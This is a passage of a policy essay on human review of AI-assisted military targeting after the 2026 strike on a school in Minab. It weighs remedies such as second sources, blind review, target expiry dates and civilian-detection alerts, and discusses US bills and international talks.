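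Sorting targets into quick and long reviews depends on accurate records. The school in Minab would probably have been given a quick review, because it was a fixed building that the database placed inside a naval base. Staff could reduce that risk by also sorting on the age of the evidence, so that a building last checked years ago gets a long review even if its surroundings look harmless on file. Sorting by the software's confidence would be riskier, because the most dangerous errors are wrong labels with high confidence scores, and those would get only a quick review.

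### A second person or a second source

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that the first could have seen, but does little about mistakes in the file itself. Suppose 100 targets on a list are wrong. In 30 cases the file contains a clue that a careful reader might notice, and in the other 70 the evidence is out of date and the file contains no such clue. If each reviewer notices half the clues, one reviewer catches 15 mistakes and two working separately catch about 22. One reviewer who also consults a new source that exposes half of the outdated entries catches 50, made up of the same 15 and 35 of the outdated entries.

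The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, takes the second approach. For its first five years, a commander or operator would have to verify each target with a secondary source. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced it in July, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the three. The bill covers force involving an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", so whether it applies to a platform like Maven depends on how officials interpret that phrase.

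A second source is worth the time only if it is independent. Two reports from the same informant, or an intercepted call and the location of the same phone, amount to little more than one source. In Kabul the strike cell had more than 60 intelligence reports, and the problem was linking them to one particular car. For a fixed building, a recent satellite image or an internet search would usually be a better second source, and in Minab either would have shown a school.

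Reviewers can also stay independent of the AI if the screen hides its answer until they have recorded their own. Of the interface changes discussed here, only this one has direct experimental support. In Swaroop's experiment, volunteers under time pressure copied fewer of the AI's bad answers when they had to answer first, though they took about a third longer. But the volunteers had all the facts they needed on the screen, so strike staff might not benefit as much.

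The design would be fairly easy to adopt for images. The software could show an analyst the building without its label and have the analyst record what it is, who seems to use it and how old the picture is. The machine's answer would appear only after that, and if the two disagreed, the file would go to somebody else. This would be much harder with a system like Lavender, whose scores draw on large amounts of data about a person's contacts and habits. To form their own view, officers would have to read the underlying intelligence, which the army had stopped requiring. The design therefore takes the most work where the machine combines the most data, which is also where a reviewer who skips the reading has almost no chance of spotting an error.

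### Expiry dates and the changes after Minab

Once a target entry passed its expiry date, staff would be unable to use it until somebody had looked at the site again. This remedy fits the failure at Minab better than the others do, because the wall between the school and the base had stood for about ten years.

An expiry rule for target entries creates work mostly in peacetime. Suppose a military keeps 12,000 targets on file and needs an hour to recheck each one. Rechecking would occupy about seven full-time analysts if entries expire after a year, and about 27 if they expire after three months. If a headquarters skipped this work, thousands of entries might lapse together at the start of a war, and commanders would want to waive the rule for all of them.

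The date therefore has to block the strike rather than just trigger a warning, since senior officers reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Iran strikes. If only a named officer could lift the block, one target at a time, bypassing it would take longer and leave a record of who did it. The block could still fail if analysts renewed entries without checking them.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. Staff also use more information from public sources, and must review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike.

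These changes address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and nobody amends the original entry, the same mistake can recur in another program or war. It is also unclear whether an old entry now blocks a strike or only triggers a flag. Some defence officials still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

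### Software that looks for civilians

Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features" in AI tools and so do not get them. He wants them to start requesting these features to avoid another Minab. A separate Just Security article likewise describes tools that could strengthen civilian protection as "de-prioritized and underfunded".

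Exceptions include Maven's civilian environment layer, Palantir's search of the no-strike list and Central Command's latest changes, though those changes came after more than 120 children had died. Lewis's remark fits that sequence. The technology to compare a target with recent images or a school's website was not new in February 2026.

Protective software has an advantage over software that proposes targets, because its false alarms take only minutes to check, while a wrongly proposed target could get people killed. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets stand beside a school or clinic that is missing from the no-strike list. An alert that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other targets would produce 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Checking all 67 at 20 minutes each would take about 22 hours of work, or little more than an hour for each of the 20 reviewers.

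The main danger would come from the two sites that the alert missed. Staff who expect a warning, as some reportedly did before the Minab strike, may be reassured when none comes. They should therefore let an alert stop a strike but never treat the absence of one as clearance. That rule is hard to follow because people come to rely on a tool that is usually right.

Detecting people is harder than detecting buildings. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. Newer models are probably much better, but a person is smaller than a tank and may be indoors. At a 60 per cent detection rate, a system would miss a lone child in a courtyard four times out of ten.

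Two of the Senate bills would require evidence on this point before deployment. Adam Schiff's bill would have the military test systems in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Elissa Slotkin's would require AI-enabled systems that use force to make no more errors than trained operators. Early Maven would have failed that standard when identifying tanks. But if errors are averaged across all targets, a system that often mistakes schools for barracks might still pass because it rarely misses tanks.

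### Pausing after grave civilian harm

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a strike, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without such checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

The Foreign Policy In Focus article on Maven proposes that when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the system involved be temporarily suspended from comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain the system's role publicly. The article adds that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or lawfulness.

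The idea comes from software engineering, where companies give a service an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. When the service exceeds it, engineers stop releasing new versions until they have understood and fixed the problem, though the service usually keeps running. The closest military equivalent would be a freeze on new versions and new uses of Maven, which is much milder than suspending it in the middle of a campaign.

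A full suspension would slow operations more than any other remedy here. American forces were striking about 42 targets an hour when the missiles hit the school, and a pause would have given Iran time to move launchers and aircraft. An enemy could also invent or exaggerate harm to cause a pause, so much would depend on what counts as credible. And suspending the software might not make strikes safer, because staff working by hand would have used the same outdated database.

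A narrower pause avoids most of these problems. After Minab, commanders could have stopped strikes on fixed buildings whose records nobody had recently checked, while continuing to attack launchers in plain view. The proposal's phrase "comparable missions" allows this.

The nearest evidence comes from Afghanistan, where the NATO-led force responded when its monthly rates of civilian harm worsened in 2011. The rates then improved, though other causes may have contributed. The response was not automatic, and it depended on having people who counted the harm.

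### The dismantled programme

The United States had begun to build such a staff. In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the plan built on work under three of his predecessors, all from the first Trump administration. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to help commanders consider civilians when planning an attack and learn from mistakes afterwards.

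The Pentagon cut the centre's staff from 40 to nine during 2025, according to a report by The Intercept summarised in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). The Pentagon also stopped developing a database for tracking civilian harm from American operations. The centre's remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike.

Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Some had helped to run it, including Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who was a senior adviser. The Pentagon halted the plan before it was fully in place, so their claim can't be tested against results. But the cuts limit what the new software can do. Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm official, working alone, would need nearly three eight-hour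 days to get through the 67 alerts in the earlier example.

Allam also reports that the administration lowered the level at which officers may authorise lethal force. That could give each approver more time, because more people can share the decisions. But the added approvers are more junior, so they are less able to resist a demand for more targets.

### What the Pentagon's directive leaves out

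The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version 2023), is the main American policy on machines and lethal force. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

The directive applies to a missile that picks out its own target, but not to software that recommends targets to a person, even if that person has little time to decide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that it leaves human judgement intact.

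Even for weapons, the directive sets no minimum time. In a June letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objects that the directive's key phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Congress has considered closing the gap through the annual defence bill. The House committee's version, approved the same day, would require the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that influences planning, target development, weapon choice and recommendations to attack. An analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington research institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the military had used many such systems to plan strikes in Iran and would now need "some kind of governance around those too".

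The Senate committee's more detailed version would, according to Liang, require systems to let operators intervene and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target. Those records could help investigators find out why a building was on a list, but they would need timestamps to show how long anyone had looked at it. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. Liang wrote in the summer that the Senate text faced an uncertain path to final passage. The Pentagon had meanwhile proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test the systems.

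Americans for Responsible Innovation and their allies asked Congress to guarantee operators "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Just Security found that none of the Senate bills specifies how much time that is. A single number would be hard to defend because launchers and warehouses call for different amounts of time. Congress could instead require the Pentagon to set a minimum time for each class of target and publish how often commanders waive it.

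Witnesses raised the same concern before Congress on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing appears to be the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission listed five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing did not test the criticism against the people who run the reviews.

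### The international talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade, and a group of experts there has worked on elements of a possible text. Any resulting rules would probably not cover strikes that a person approves in seconds. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons, which by definition act without further human intervention. Even a brief approval is intervention in the ordinary sense of the word. The experts could write a stricter definition, under which an approval counts only if the person had the time and information to refuse. They would have good reason to, because otherwise a state could avoid the rules by having someone press a button before each strike.

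A broader UN discussion does cover decision support. For exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Human Rights Watch urged states to address software that weakens the judgement it is supposed to assist. It fears that civilian protection "drifts downward" as governments come to accept a machine's probabilities in place of a legal assessment.

At talks in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not cover conventional strikes like those in Iran, even when an officer has little time to approve each one.
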